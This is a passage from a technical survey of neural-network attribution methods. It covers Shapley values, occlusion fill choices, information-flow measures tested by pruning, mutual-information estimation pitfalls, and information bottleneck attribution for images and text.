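$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big].$$

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, adapt a result from game theory to show that Shapley values are the only additive scores with three properties. The scores satisfy completeness, absent features score zero, and a feature's score can't fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before in every context. The theorem takes the value function $v$ as given, so it doesn't determine how to represent an absent feature.

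Calculating Shapley values exactly takes $2^d$ runs, one for each subset of the $d$ features. That is about a million runs for 20 features and $10^{30}$ for 100. Shapley sampling draws random orders of the features instead. For each order, we start from the baseline, add the features one by one and credit each with the change in output it causes, then average these credits over $m$ orders. All orders share the same first and last input, so this takes $m(d-1)+2$ runs, or 19,802 for 200 orders of 100 tokens. The changes within each order sum to $f(x)-f(x')$, so the scores satisfy completeness even after a single order. This means that, unlike with integrated gradients, we can't detect that we have used too few samples by checking the sum.

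LIME lies between occlusion and Shapley values in the "not good" example. If all four maskings get equal weight, its coefficients are 0.5 and −2, the Shapley values. If $\sigma$ is tiny, only the full phrase and the single removals matter, and the coefficients approach −1 and −3.5, the occlusion scores. Lundberg and Lee derive weights that make the regression return Shapley values for any number of features:

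$$\pi(z) = \frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{|z|}\,|z|\,(d-|z|)},$$

where $|z|$ is the number of features kept. The weight is infinite for the empty and full inputs, which forces the fit to satisfy completeness. They call this method Kernel SHAP and report that it needs fewer model runs than Shapley sampling for similar accuracy.

### Redundant features hide one another

When two features carry the same evidence, removing one leaves the other in place, so both get low scores, like the two switches earlier. *One Fact, Many Places* (Yuan, Yao et al., 2026) measured this effect on four models that answer questions about long documents. One question asked for a percentage that appeared in a chart, in the text beside it, and again in a chart and a sentence 27 pages later. Each model was tested on 25 to 32 questions it had already answered correctly. Masking only the passage or chart that the benchmark lists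 as the evidence left 76% to 94% of the answers correct, while masking every identified copy left only 20% to 53% correct. These questions were chosen because their evidence was duplicated, so the figures don't show how common the problem is, but about a fifth of the questions in the paper's main sample from one benchmark had duplicated evidence.

Masking every copy shows that the answer depends on the fact. It can't show which copy the model read, as Yuan and colleagues note.

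Methods that mask many features at once do detect copies, but they divide the credit among them. Yuan and colleagues also fitted a sparse linear model to 128 random maskings per input, much as LIME does. When a copy was present, the listed evidence scored about a third as high as comparable evidence without a copy, and its average rank fell from 2.7 to 13. All the copies together got about the normal score. A reader who checks only the top few passages could therefore miss a fact because the document repeats it.

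Another solution is to remove related features together. Deiseroth and colleagues suppress each token along with others that have similar enough embeddings, which matters most for images, where one object covers many tokens. Yuan and colleagues use a model to find copies automatically, which recovers 78% of the effect of masking all known copies. Both approaches depend on finding the right groups. Testing every pair among 100 tokens would take 4,950 runs and still miss a fact stated three times, because removing any two tokens would leave at least one copy.

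### Correlated features and arbitrary shares

Correlated features can make attribution scores arbitrary even when the model is linear. Suppose two features are always equal in the data, and the model is $f = ax_1 + (1-a)x_2$. The output on real data is the same for every value of $a$, so training could produce any of them. At the input (1, 1) with a baseline of zero, occlusion and Shapley values both give the features scores of $a$ and $1-a$. Models that behave identically on every real input could therefore have scores of 0.5 and 0.5, 1 and 0, or 3 and −2.

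These scores describe the weights correctly, but they come from inputs such as (1, 0), which never occur. Lundberg and Lee's definition of an absent feature avoids such inputs by averaging the output over the values the feature could take, given the features that are present. In the example, each feature then gets 0.5 whatever $a$ is, so $x_2$ gets half the credit even when $a = 1$ and the model does not use $x_2$.

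These conditional averages are hard to estimate, and Kernel SHAP usually treats the features as independent. Sarpong and Commey observe that its scores depend on this assumption. Sengupta, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Correlation-Aware Feature Attribution Based Explainable AI*, score correlated features as one group in their rankings for whole datasets. This avoids dividing the credit among those features but does not show which feature in the group the model uses.

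### The fill value changes the question

An occlusion score holds only for the replacement used to compute it. Replacing "burgers" with "pizza" rather than UNK, for example, might leave "fries" just as likely as before. The replacement can also add evidence of its own. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) shows a brain scan that a classifier correctly labels "tumor". Blacking out irrelevant patches changes the label to "healthy", although the tumour is still visible. The blacked-out scan is off-distribution, and occlusion would wrongly count those patches as evidence for a tumour.

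Sridhar and colleagues measure this bias by masking random features and computing the KL divergence between the classes predicted for masked and clean inputs. A value of zero means the masking doesn't shift the overall mix of predictions. On one set of medical images, black patches gave 0.170 and patches in the dataset's average colour gave 0.097. But no simple fill worked well across all their data.

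They propose a linear correction to the model's outputs, trained so that predictions on masked inputs match those on the originals. This greatly reduced the bias on several datasets. However, the training target stays "tumor" even when the random mask covers the tumour, so the correction may also remove some of the real effect that an attribution should measure. The scores also describe the corrected model rather than the original one.

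### Window size, and a test on flood maps

Small windows often leave enough of an object visible for the model to recognise it, while large ones also cover its surroundings. Ancona and colleagues found that occlusion maps for one photograph focused on the main subject only when the patches were large. *Grad-CAM* (2016) tried squares from 10 to 90 pixels wide and settled on 35 based on how the map looked, as a compromise between sharpness and smoothness.

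In *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI*, Schlegel and Hänsch (2026) varied both window and fill for a network that finds flooded areas in satellite radar images. They used about 450 labelled images, each 512 pixels square, from eleven floods. Their windows were 8, 32 or 128 pixels wide, either side by side or overlapping by half, and they also tried superpixels of similar sizes. They scored each window by the average drop in the probability of water across the area the network had marked as water, excluding the covered pixels.

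Larger windows gave larger scores, since a 128-pixel window replaces a sixteenth of the image. They also covered narrow rivers and their banks together, so their scores couldn't be assigned to either one alone. Small windows separated the two but needed many more runs, 4,096 for side-by-side 8-pixel windows compared with 16 for 128-pixel ones. Superpixels followed the shapes in the image best.

The choice of fill could reverse the signs of the scores in the map. In a group of images with wide rivers, filling windows with the average land value gave water positive scores and land negative ones, while shuffling the pixels inside each window did the opposite. Filling with the image's minimum value gave mostly positive scores to both, with land scoring higher than water. Calm water looks dark on radar, so filling with the minimum value in effect replaces land with water, whereas filling with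 the land average replaces water with land. Shuffling keeps the brightness but breaks up the shoreline.

Schlegel and Hänsch then removed regions from highest score to lowest and measured how well the predicted flood still overlapped with the labelled one, on a scale from 0 to 1. For the wide-river images, removing 30% of the regions in the order given by the land-average map reduced the overlap to about 0.3. When they used the minimum-value map's order, the overlap stayed near 0.8 at first and fell sharply only after they had removed about 70%. This favours the land average for these images, although the result also depends on the fill used in the removal test. In three of the five groups of images, the land-average maps did little better than the minimum-value ones, and Schlegel and Hänsch don't recommend one fill for every scene.

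The removal test used 44 images and one network, and the researchers formed the groups partly from the scores of land-average maps. This grouping partly accounts for the consistent signs within each group under the land-average fill, but not for the reversal under shuffling. Two other fills, random local values and patches from other images, gave maps much like the land-average ones. This similarity is weak support for the land-average maps, because most of the random replacements were also land.

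### Cost and input length

Doubling a prompt's length at least quadruples the total work, because there are more single removals to run and each run is slower. The runs can proceed in parallel, though. Deiseroth and colleagues' method took one to three seconds to score the 144 tokens of an image, about ten times as long as a gradient-based method. It used about as much memory as an ordinary forward pass, while the gradient-based method used more than twice as much.

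*Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (2026) gives a randomised algorithm that estimates all the leave-one-out scores together. It needs roughly the computation of one pass through the model divided by an error parameter $\varepsilon$, up to logarithmic factors, with no separate factor for the number of tokens. This removes much of the computation that leave-one-out requires on long prompts, but each score still measures the effect of a single removal, so a repeated fact can score low because its other copies remain in the prompt.

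## Mutual information carried along a network's edges

We can measure Shannon information without changing the input or the network. We run the network on many inputs, record the signals inside it and calculate how much information they carry about some variable. Venkatesh and colleagues define information flow from these observations alone. They developed the theory for neuroscience, but it covers any system of nodes that send signals to one another in discrete steps, including a feedforward neural network, where each layer is a step.

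The experimenter chooses a random variable $M$, called the message, such as the true class of each input. $M$ enters the network at the first step. At every later step, each node computes a function of the signals it received, possibly using its own randomness, and sends the results along its outgoing edges. $X(E)$ is the signal on edge $E$.

### Messages that no single edge carries

Venkatesh and colleagues want a definition under which, if no edge carries information about $M$ at one step, no edge carries any afterwards. The obvious rule, that an edge carries information about $M$ if $I(M;X(E)) > 0$, does not meet this requirement. In the earlier coin-flip example, one edge carries a coin flip $Z$ and another records whether $M$ and $Z$ differ, so under this rule the message would vanish from the network and reappear one step later at a node that receives both signals.

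Two natural repairs still miss edges that help carry $M$. The first also counts an edge if its signal depends on $M$ once we know the signal on one other edge. It fails when the sender makes two coin flips, $Z_1$ and $Z_2$, and sends $Z_1$, $Z_2$ and the parity of $M$, $Z_1$ and $Z_2$ on three edges, because any two of these signals together reveal nothing about $M$. The second repair conditions on all the other edges at that step. It fails when the network sends every signal twice, because each copy adds nothing once we know the other.

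The definition that works lets us choose which edges to condition on. Edge $E$ carries information about $M$ if

$$I\big(M; X(E) \mid X(S)\big) > 0$$

for at least one set $S$ of other edges at the same step, including the empty set. With two coin flips, $S$ contains both other edges. With duplicated signals, it contains one copy of the complementary signal.

The chain rule for mutual information shows why messages can no longer vanish and reappear. For edges $E_1, \dots, E_n$ at one step,

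$$I\big(M; X(E_1),\dots,X(E_n)\big) = \sum_i I\big(M; X(E_i) \mid X(E_1),\dots,X(E_{i-1})\big).$$

Every term on the right has the form used in the definition. If no edge carries information about $M$, all the terms are zero, so the signals taken together are independent of $M$. Later nodes compute their signals only from these and fresh randomness, so their signals are independent of $M$ too.

Venkatesh and colleagues also prove that if the signals leaving a node depend on $M$, at least one chain of edges leads there from the input nodes, and every edge in the chain carries information about $M$. If there were no such chain, we could draw a boundary between the input nodes and that node, crossed only by edges without flow. Everything beyond the boundary would then be independent of $M$, contradicting the assumption.

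Oddly, the definition counts the edge carrying $Z$ as carrying information about $M$, even though the node that produced $Z$ generated it from a coin flip and never received $M$. Venkatesh and colleagues accept this because $Z$ and the signal that mixes it with $M$ have the same statistical relationship to $M$. A purely observational measure therefore could not attribute information about $M$ to one and not the other.

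### Testing flow by pruning

Venkatesh, Dutta and colleagues (2021), in *Can Information Flows Suggest Targets for Interventions in Neural Circuits?*, tested whether such flows predict what happens when someone removes an edge. For this they needed an amount of flow rather than a yes or no. All edges leaving a neuron carry the same activation multiplied by different weights, so they defined the flow for the neuron $V$ and then weighted it for each outgoing edge:

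$$F_M(V) = \max_S I\big(M; X(V) \mid X(S)\big), \qquad F_M(E) = |w(E)|\,F_M(V).$$

They describe the weighting as heuristic. Multiplying a signal by a nonzero weight doesn't change the information in it, so $F_M(E)$ is no longer a number of bits. It also depends on how the network's weights are scaled. In the networks they tested, halving a neuron's incoming weights and bias and doubling its outgoing weights would leave every output the same but double the flow on each of its outgoing edges.

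They tracked two messages. One was the true label, whose flow should support accuracy, and the other was a protected attribute such as sex, whose flow should produce bias. To estimate the information in a set of activations, they trained support vector machines, a standard type of classifier, to predict the message from them. If the message is a balanced yes-or-no variable and the classifier is right with probability $a$, then Fano's inequality gives

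$$I \ge 1 - H_b(1-a),$$

where $H_b(p)$ is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability $p$. An accuracy of 80% from one neuron implies at least 0.28 bits, and 90% from two neurons implies at least 0.53. The estimated conditional information in the second neuron is the difference, 0.25 bits. But the difference between two lower bounds isn't itself a bound, and it can come out negative when an extra neuron confuses the classifier. The researchers replaced negative values with zero.

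The first dataset was artificial, with three features, two of which helped to predict the label for only one of the two groups. The second was a modified version of Adult, a 1994 US census dataset used to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000. The researchers selected 10,600 records, split almost equally between men and women and between high and low earners, so that two thirds of the men but only one third of the women had high incomes. A small network had one hidden layer of three neurons and received education, working hours and age. A larger one had two such layers and also received information about occupation and type of employer. Neither network received sex as an input, so any information about sex that flowed through them came from features correlated with it.

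For each setting, they trained 100 networks from different starting weights, removed one edge at a time, and measured the change in accuracy and bias. Bias here means how well the network's output predicted the protected attribute. The table gives the correlation between an edge's flow and each change. Negative values mean that removing edges with more flow tended to cause larger drops in accuracy or bias.

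| Data and network | Message | First layer of edges | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial, small | Label | −0.35 | −0.20 | |
| Artificial, small | Protected attribute | −0.47 | −0.03 | |
| Modified Adult, small | Label | −0.77 | −0.11 | |
| Modified Adult, small | Sex | −0.52 | −0.18 | |
| Modified Adult, larger | Label | −0.57 | −0.51 | −0.04 |
| Modified Adult, larger | Sex | −0.62 | −0.48 | −0.10 |

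Flow predicted the effect of pruning moderately well in early layers and poorly in the last. Venkatesh and colleagues suspect that redundancy explains the difference, since two output neurons represent the same yes-or-no answer, so cutting an edge to one leaves the other intact. In a deeper network that classified handwritten digits, with five hidden layers of six neurons, the correlations between flow and the effect of pruning ranged from −0.19 to 0.12. The factor $|w(E)|$ may also produce part of the correlation, because removing a large weight tends to have a larger effect regardless of what the edge carries.

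The researchers then gradually weakened the neurons or edges with the highest ratio of bias flow to accuracy flow. On the artificial data, this reduced bias by almost 10 percentage points and accuracy by 2 points. Choosing targets by the opposite ratio increased bias and reduced accuracy. In the small census network, random pruning gave results between those of the two strategies, which suggests that the flows helped to find good targets. The researchers warn that they haven't tested the method rigorously enough for use in real systems, and they expect methods that directly optimise the trade-off between bias and accuracy to do better.

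A later experiment gives stronger support for a related measure. In *Shannon observables*, Gutknecht, Rosas and colleagues (2025) trained ten small digit classifiers whose activations could take only eight values, which let them compute information directly from frequencies. For each neuron in three five-neuron layers, they calculated how much information it carried about the digit beyond what the other four carried, then set the neuron to zero. The rank correlation between this information and the resulting loss of accuracy was 0.72, while weight sizes and a gradient-based score largely failed to predict the loss.

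Conditioning on all the other neurons is one of the repairs that failed for tracing a message, because it gives duplicated signals a score of zero. That score is mostly an advantage for predicting the effect of removing a single neuron, since a duplicate can protect the network. But the weights applied to the surviving copy may not compensate for the loss, so removing a neuron with a score of zero can still affect the network's output.

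### Flow describes a population of inputs

The flow on an edge of the census network is the same for someone who works 60 hours a week as for someone who works 20, so it can't explain the prediction for either of them.

The mismatch with feature attribution is clearest at the input layer, where the signal $X(V)$ is the feature itself. If the message is the true label, $F_M(V)$ measures how informative the feature is about that label in the data. This value would be the same for every model, including an untrained one, and only the weight factor depends on the model. Using the model's own output as the message would fix this, but the result would still be an average over inputs.

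Mutual information is the average of $\log_2 \big(p(m \mid x)/p(m)\big)$ over all cases, so we could score each case by its own term. If half of all people in the data have high incomes, and three quarters of those who work 60 hours do, then working 60 hours provides $\log_2 1.5 = 0.58$ bits in favour of a high income. However, this figure describes people who work 60 hours, and would be the same if the model ignored hours. Information bottleneck attribution instead calculates bits for one input by adding noise to the network.

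### Infinite information and arbitrary bins

In the pruning test, each message was a yes-or-no variable, so it could carry at most 1 bit. Many studies instead measure how much information a layer retains about the whole input. *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) points out that this quantity is provably either infinite or constant in deterministic networks with strictly increasing activation functions, such as the sigmoid. For example, suppose a layer halves a number that can take any value between 0 and 1. The result determines the original to infinitely many decimal places, so the mutual information is infinite. In a finite dataset, distinct inputs almost always have distinct activations, so the activations identify the input. For 50,000 different images, the mutual information is then $\log_2 50{,}000$, or about 15.6 bits, at every layer and stage of training.

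Researchers get more varied numbers by sorting activations into bins or by adding noise to them. *On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers* (Geiger, 2020) shows that these numbers depend heavily on the bin width or the amount of noise. Suppose one neuron's activations for four inputs are 0.12, 0.27, 0.81 and 0.96. Bins of width 1 give 0 bits, bins of width 0.5 give 1 bit and bins of width 0.1 give 2 bits. Dividing all four activations by ten loses no information, but bins of width 0.1 then give 0 bits. The estimate therefore reflects how spread out the activations are relative to the bin width. Geiger considers this geometry worth studying, but argues that results from different estimators can't be compared directly.

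The estimate also depends on the layer's width. *Information Bottleneck* (2021) notes that with $m$ bins for each of $d$ neurons, it can't exceed $d \log_2 m$. With 30 bins per neuron, that limit is 9.8 bits for two neurons and 58.9 bits for twelve. As a result, a network can appear to violate the data processing inequality, the theorem that a layer can't contain more information about the input than the layer it was computed from. Geiger describes a network whose third hidden layer had two neurons and whose fourth had twelve. The estimate was higher for the fourth layer throughout training, although the true information can't have increased from the third layer to the fourth.

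Networks whose activations take only a few values allow exact calculation, but most networks that people want to explain aren't of this kind.

### Conductance and recoverability

Some researchers use the terms of information theory but measure a different quantity. Dabounou and Baazzouz (2024) studied the image classifiers VGG16 and ResNet50 in *Enhancing Neural Network Interpretability Through Conductance-Based Information Plane Analysis*. An information plane plots each layer by its information about the input and about the label. Dabounou and Baazzouz replaced each layer's activations with $C = Jx$, where $J$ contains the gradients of the activations with respect to the input. They call this conductance, but it is input times gradient applied to a layer, whereas the earlier measure called conductance is a sum over a path.

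Since the input determines $C$, they set $H(C \mid X)$ to zero and take the information about the input to be

$$H(C) = \tfrac12 \log\big((2\pi e)^d \det(J\Sigma J^\top)\big),$$

which is the entropy formula for a Gaussian variable, with $\Sigma$ the covariance of the inputs. For continuous variables, however, this formula gives differential entropy, for which the conditional term is minus infinity rather than zero. With a single input of variance 1, a gradient of 1 gives 2.05 bits and a gradient of 0.1 gives −1.27 bits. Mutual information can never be negative, and its true value in both cases is infinite. The formula also treats $J$ as constant, although it changes from one input to another in any nonlinear network. What remains is a measure of how strongly a layer reacts to typical variation in the input, which is closer to a gradient method than to Shannon's measure.

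The data processing inequality holds for any distribution of inputs, so any estimate that shows activations gaining information must be wrong. Dabounou and Baazzouz report that information rises in some later layers, and they conclude that the rise is real because several estimators agree on it for ordinary activations. That agreement is weak evidence because binning and noise-based estimators both respond to geometry, as Geiger explains.

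Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026), in *Layer-Wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, are more careful about the distinction. They take the small patch of data that a convolutional layer reads at one position, and train a linear decoder to reconstruct it from the layer's output. Recoverability is the share of the patch's variance that the decoder reconstructs on new images:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\text{mean squared error}}{\text{variance of the patches}}.$$

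They measured this in nine image classifiers, using 40,000 images to train the decoders and 8,000 to test them. In seven of the nine, recoverability fell from about 1 in the first layer to between 0.1 and 0.4 in the last, counting only layers that read more than one pixel position. Compression predicted recoverability more consistently than depth did. It was measured as the number of directions needed to describe 98% of the variation in the patches, divided by the number of output channels. Layers with a ratio below 1 had recoverability near 1 at any depth. Replacing trained weights with random ones usually changed average recoverability by only a few hundredths, and the trained weights had lower averages in 10 of 13 networks. Recoverability therefore seems to depend mostly on the architecture and the layer's inputs.

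Recoverability and mutual information can rank layers in opposite orders. Suppose a patch varies in two independent directions, with variances of 100 and 1. One layer transmits only the first direction, with noise of variance 1, which gives 3.3 bits and a recoverability of 0.98. Another transmits both directions, with noise of variance 10 on the first and 0.001 on the second. This gives 6.7 bits but a recoverability of only 0.91, because recoverability depends mostly on the first direction, which has most of the variance. Spiridonov and colleagues found such reversals in a simplified model of real layers, where trained filters sometimes carried less information than random filters but had higher recoverability.

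Recoverability is also local. A layer can preserve nearly everything it receives even if earlier layers have already discarded most of the photograph.

### Information that later layers don't use

Even an exact measurement of the information in a layer doesn't show whether the rest of the network uses it. In one of the counterexamples that led Venkatesh and colleagues to run their pruning test, a neuron carries a lot of information about a protected attribute, but all its outgoing weights are zero. Weighting the flow by $|w|$ handles this case, but it doesn't help if the neuron feeds only into neurons whose own outgoing weights are all zero.

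Conversely, a neuron whose activation is independent of the message has no flow, but removing it can change how much the output depends on the message. This can happen when the neuron acts as a gate that controls whether another neuron passes the message on.

Trained networks contain unused information. Researchers look for it with probes, which are classifiers trained to predict a property from a layer's activations. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) examined cases where a language model chose the wrong answer from about 50 candidates. In one setting, a linear probe on the final layer recovered the right answer 73.9% of the time, about 37 times the chance rate.

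Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, trained a vision transformer, whose tokens are image patches, to count up to ten black shapes, then compared probes with activation patching. In the final layers, a probe could read the count with over 90% accuracy from a single patch containing an object, but replacing that patch's activation with one from an image with a different count had no effect on the answer. In the middle layers, the extra token that the model uses for its final classification already encoded the count, but patching it didn't change the answer either.

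In the middle layers, patches containing objects showed the reverse pattern. Linear probes predicted the count from them poorly, but moving one object's activation from an image with two objects to an image with one changed the answer from 1 to 2. The activation must have carried some information about the count, so a linear probe's poor performance doesn't prove that the information is absent. Huang and Chang suggest that attention was still reading from these patches at that depth and had stopped by the final layers, though they call this account preliminary.

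Separating used from unused information therefore requires an intervention. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) breaks activations into features and compares those that a probe relies on with those that affect the model's behaviour. Removing features that both the probe and the model used changed the model's output far more often than removing the same number that only the probe used. Venkatesh and colleagues similarly propose that neuroscientists measure information flow to narrow down the candidate sites, then stimulate those sites to find out which ones matter.

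## Information bottleneck attribution, which adds noise and counts bits

Information bottleneck attribution (IBA) combines an intervention with a measurement in bits. As described earlier, Schulz and colleagues look for the noisiest feature map that still lets the network recognise an image, and score each location by the bits that survive. The name comes from the information bottleneck principle, which looks for a compressed variable $Z$ that shares as much information as possible with a target $Y$ and as little as possible with the input $X$:

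$$\max\; I(Y;Z) - \beta\, I(X;Z).$$

The number $\beta$ sets how much each bit costs.

### Mixing a feature map with noise

The method starts from a trained classifier and a layer whose feature maps still preserve the image's layout. Schulz and colleagues run the network on many images and record the mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$ of each activation in that layer. For the image they want to explain, they then replace the activations $R$ with

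$$Z = \lambda R + (1-\lambda)\,\epsilon, \qquad \epsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(\mu, \sigma^2).$$

Every activation has its own $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. At $\lambda = 1$ it passes unchanged, and at $\lambda = 0$ the later layers receive only noise. The noise has the same mean and variance as the activation, so even a fully noisy value stays within the usual range. Intermediate values of $\lambda$ reduce the variance. At $\lambda = 0.5$, signal and noise each contribute a quarter of the usual variance, so $Z$ has only half the variance of the later layers' usual input.

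The network's weights stay fixed while an optimiser adjusts $\lambda$ to minimise

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{CE} + \beta\, \mathcal{L}_I.$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{CE}$ is the cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, which is low when the target class has a high probability. $\mathcal{L}_I$ is the information penalty, summed over the whole feature map. To keep $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, Schulz and colleagues write it as $\mathrm{sigmoid}(\alpha)$. They start at $\alpha = 5$, where $\lambda$ is about 0.993 and almost everything passes. They take ten optimisation steps, each on ten copies of the image with different noise, so a heatmap requires 100 noisy runs. They then sum the penalty over the channels at each location and stretch the resulting grid to the size of the image.

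### The cost of one activation

The cost of an activation is the KL divergence between its noisy version and pure noise. Both are normal distributions, so there is a simple formula. If $t$ is the activation's distance from its mean in standard deviations, the cost in bits is

$$\log_2\frac{1}{1-\lambda} + \frac{(1-\lambda)^2 + \lambda^2t^2 - 1}{2\ln 2}.$$

With $\lambda = 0.5$, an activation two standard deviations from its mean contributes $1 + 0.25/1.386$, or about 1.18 bits, while one at its mean contributes $1 - 0.75/1.386$, or about 0.46 bits.

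The second figure is above zero even though the activation is exactly average, because halving the noise keeps $Z$ closer to the mean than pure noise would be. $Z$ then carries the information that the activation is ordinary, which may be useful to later layers. A bright spot in the heatmap therefore doesn't have to be a place where the network responded strongly. Two activations with equal noise can also differ by 0.72 bits solely because one is more unusual in the data.

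The bits also don't measure influence on the target, so a region with 3 bits needn't affect the prediction three times as much as a region with 1 bit. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Narrowing Information Bottleneck Theory for Multimodal Image-Text Representations Interpretability*, object that the method uses the target to optimise $\lambda$ but not to compute the scores from $\lambda$.

### Why the cost is an upper bound, on average

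The exact mutual information between $R$ and $Z$ is the average KL divergence of $P(Z \mid R)$ from $P(Z)$, the distribution of $Z$ over all images. Nobody can calculate $P(Z)$ for a real network, because that would mean integrating over every possible feature map. Schulz and colleagues substitute a simple distribution $Q(Z)$, in which every activation is normal and independent of the others. For any $Q$,

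$$\log\frac{p(z \mid r)}{p(z)} = \log\frac{p(z \mid r)}{q(z)} - \log\frac{p(z)}{q(z)}.$$

Averaging both sides over $R$ and $Z$ gives

$$I(R;Z) = \mathbb{E}_R\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P(Z \mid R)\,\|\,Q(Z))\big] - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P(Z)\,\|\,Q(Z)).$$

The last term is a KL divergence, so it can't be negative. Dropping it leaves $\mathcal{L}_I$, which is therefore at least as large as the mutual information.

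For a single normally distributed activation with $\lambda = 0.5$ on every image, the true mutual information is 0.5 bits, but IBA's average estimate is 0.64. The estimate is 0.14 bits too high because $Q$ doesn't account for the reduced variance of $Z$. Assuming that activations are independent adds to the error. If two channels always carry the same value, each with its own noise, together they provide 0.79 bits, but IBA's estimate is 1.28. Schulz and colleagues acknowledge that activations aren't independent, and point out that the error can only make the estimate too high.

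However, the upper bound holds only for the average over images. In the single-activation example, the divergence from the true $P(Z)$ is 1.58 bits for an image whose activation lies two standard deviations from the mean, but IBA gives 1.18 bits. A heatmap shows values for one image, so the proof doesn't establish that they are upper bounds.

### What a score of zero guarantees

This problem doesn't affect the guarantee about zero scores, which doesn't depend on averaging. The bit count rises above zero as soon as $\lambda$ does, so a location can score zero only if all its channels are pure noise. If the network still predicts the class with the noise added, it does so without the information at that location. The unaltered network may still use that information, as the monkey example showed.

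The condition about the prediction matters because a heatmap made with too much noise can have zeros everywhere, so a user should check the target's probability with the bottleneck in place. The guarantee also applies to cells of a feature map, not pixels. Each cell depends on a patch of the image that overlaps its neighbours' patches, so some information about a pixel under a zero-scored cell may pass through a neighbouring cell. And since a sigmoid never reaches zero, actual heatmaps only approach the zero scores that the guarantee requires.

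The bottleneck can also change the prediction. When Schulz and colleagues tested the image classifier ResNet-50, its accuracy was 76.0% on its own and 98.4% with a bottleneck fitted to each image at their preferred $\beta$. They explain the rise by the removal of evidence against the correct class. This is plausible because the optimiser is given the correct class and can add noise wherever something contradicts it. But when the bottleneck corrects a wrong prediction, the heatmap explains a prediction that the network did not make on its own.

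*Comprehensive Information Bottleneck for Unveiling Universal Attribution to Interpret Vision Transformers* (Hong, Kim and colleagues, 2025) introduces CoIBA, a later version with the same property. In supplementary tests on a vision transformer, the bottleneck with $\beta = 1$ preserved 98.8% of the predictions that were correct without noise and corrected 88.8% of those that were wrong. With $\beta = 10$, it preserved only 15.2% of the correct predictions. The supplement's table of settings lists 10 as the chosen value, but its discussion explains why 1 was chosen. If the table is right, the guarantee would apply to few of that model's heatmaps.

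Training a network with the bottleneck already inside avoids the gap between the noisy network and the original. *From independent patches to coordinated attention* (2026) does this for vision transformers, placing bottlenecks on what the attention heads add to the residual stream. The bits are then measured on the network that people use, but the method can't explain a network already trained without bottlenecks.

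### A network that predicts the mask

Schulz and colleagues also offer a version that doesn't need a new optimisation for every image. In the Readout Bottleneck, a second network learns to predict $\lambda$ from feature maps at several depths, using the same loss over the whole training set. This second network has only three convolutional layers, each of which processes one location at a time. Explaining an image takes one pass to collect the feature maps, plus another to apply the noise if the user wants to see its effect.

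At the preferred $\beta$, the Readout version lowered ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.0% to 66.0%, whereas the per-image version raised it, probably because the second network has to produce a mask without being given the correct class. Not having the class makes the Readout heatmaps less likely to explain a prediction the classifier didn't make, but they do worse on the benchmarks. Schulz and colleagues recommend the per-image version, which also needs no training beyond estimating the means and variances.

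### From feature maps to tokens

Jiang, Tang and colleagues (2020), in *Inserting Information Bottlenecks for Attribution in Transformers*, applied IBA to BERT, a transformer for classifying and analysing text. They usually added the noise after layer 9 of 12, and summed the bits over each position's vector to score the token there. In a film review that BERT had classified as positive, "liked" and "intrigued" scored highest in most layers.

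By layer 9, though, attention has moved content between positions. The bits at the position of "liked" measure what the model stores there, some of which may come from other words. Adding noise after layer 1 would reduce this problem, because each position there still mostly represents its own token, but it would miss what happens in later layers.

Jiang and colleagues removed the 11% of tokens that each method scored highest. On four of five test sets, removing the tokens selected by IBA lowered the target's probability more than removing those selected by integrated gradients or LIME. Both of the other methods did better than IBA on the fifth, a set of news articles. The comparison favours IBA somewhat, because memory limits restricted integrated gradients to 10 steps and LIME to 100 samples, far fewer than the methods' developers used or recommended.

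### Adding the noise to the pixels

Stretching a coarse grid over an image makes blurry heatmaps. Moving the bottleneck to an earlier layer gives a finer grid, but Zhang, Li and colleagues (2021) found in *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* that it also makes the Gaussian approximation worse, so the information penalty becomes too high and the optimiser adds too much noise. In their example, a broom stands out when the bottleneck is in a deep layer and fades as the bottleneck moves towards the input. They also object that stretching the grid only makes sense for networks that preserve the image's layout. On a recurrent network, which reads a text one word at a time, IBA gave high scores to every word in a film review.

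Their alternative, InputIBA, has three stages:

1. It runs ordinary IBA at a deep layer, where the approximation is reasonable.
2. It trains a small generative model to find noise for the input that produces the same distribution at that layer.
3. It uses this noisy input as the reference distribution $Q$ for a second bottleneck on the input itself, and returns the mask from that bottleneck as the attribution.

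A mask value of zero means that the pixel is pure noise, so the guarantee now applies to pixels, but the scores are no longer in bits. The information penalty has also changed, because the reference already contains part of the image. Under the method's formula, a pixel that the second stage lets through completely adds no penalty in the third, whatever its mask value. The final map therefore depends heavily on the deep-layer result it was meant to improve on. The method also took 24 seconds per image and still assumes that pixels are independent.

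In *Diffusion Models for Attribution*, Chen, Li and colleagues drop the Gaussian assumption about the signal. They train a network to choose a signal-to-noise ratio for each pixel, and penalise the average logarithm of these ratios. They then estimate the information from how well a diffusion model, which learns to remove noise from images, reconstructs the pixels at each noise level. Their maps needed less than 3% of the pixel values to bring the classifier back to 90% confidence, while the other methods needed at least 13%. The test favours their method because it fills the remaining pixels with noise, much as the training does.

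Chen and colleagues call their penalty equivalent to minimising mutual information. Adding noise does reduce information, but the penalty and mutual information can favour different distributions of noise across pixels. Reducing a pixel's signal-to-noise ratio from one thousandth to one millionth lowers the penalty as much as reducing it from one thousand to one, although the first change removes almost no information.

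Other researchers have extended the method beyond still images. *Extending Information Bottleneck Attribution to Video Sequences* (2025) applies it to video. In *IBCircuit*, Bian et al. use a bottleneck for component attribution, which finds the internal components responsible for a language model's behaviour.

### The layer and the price of a bit

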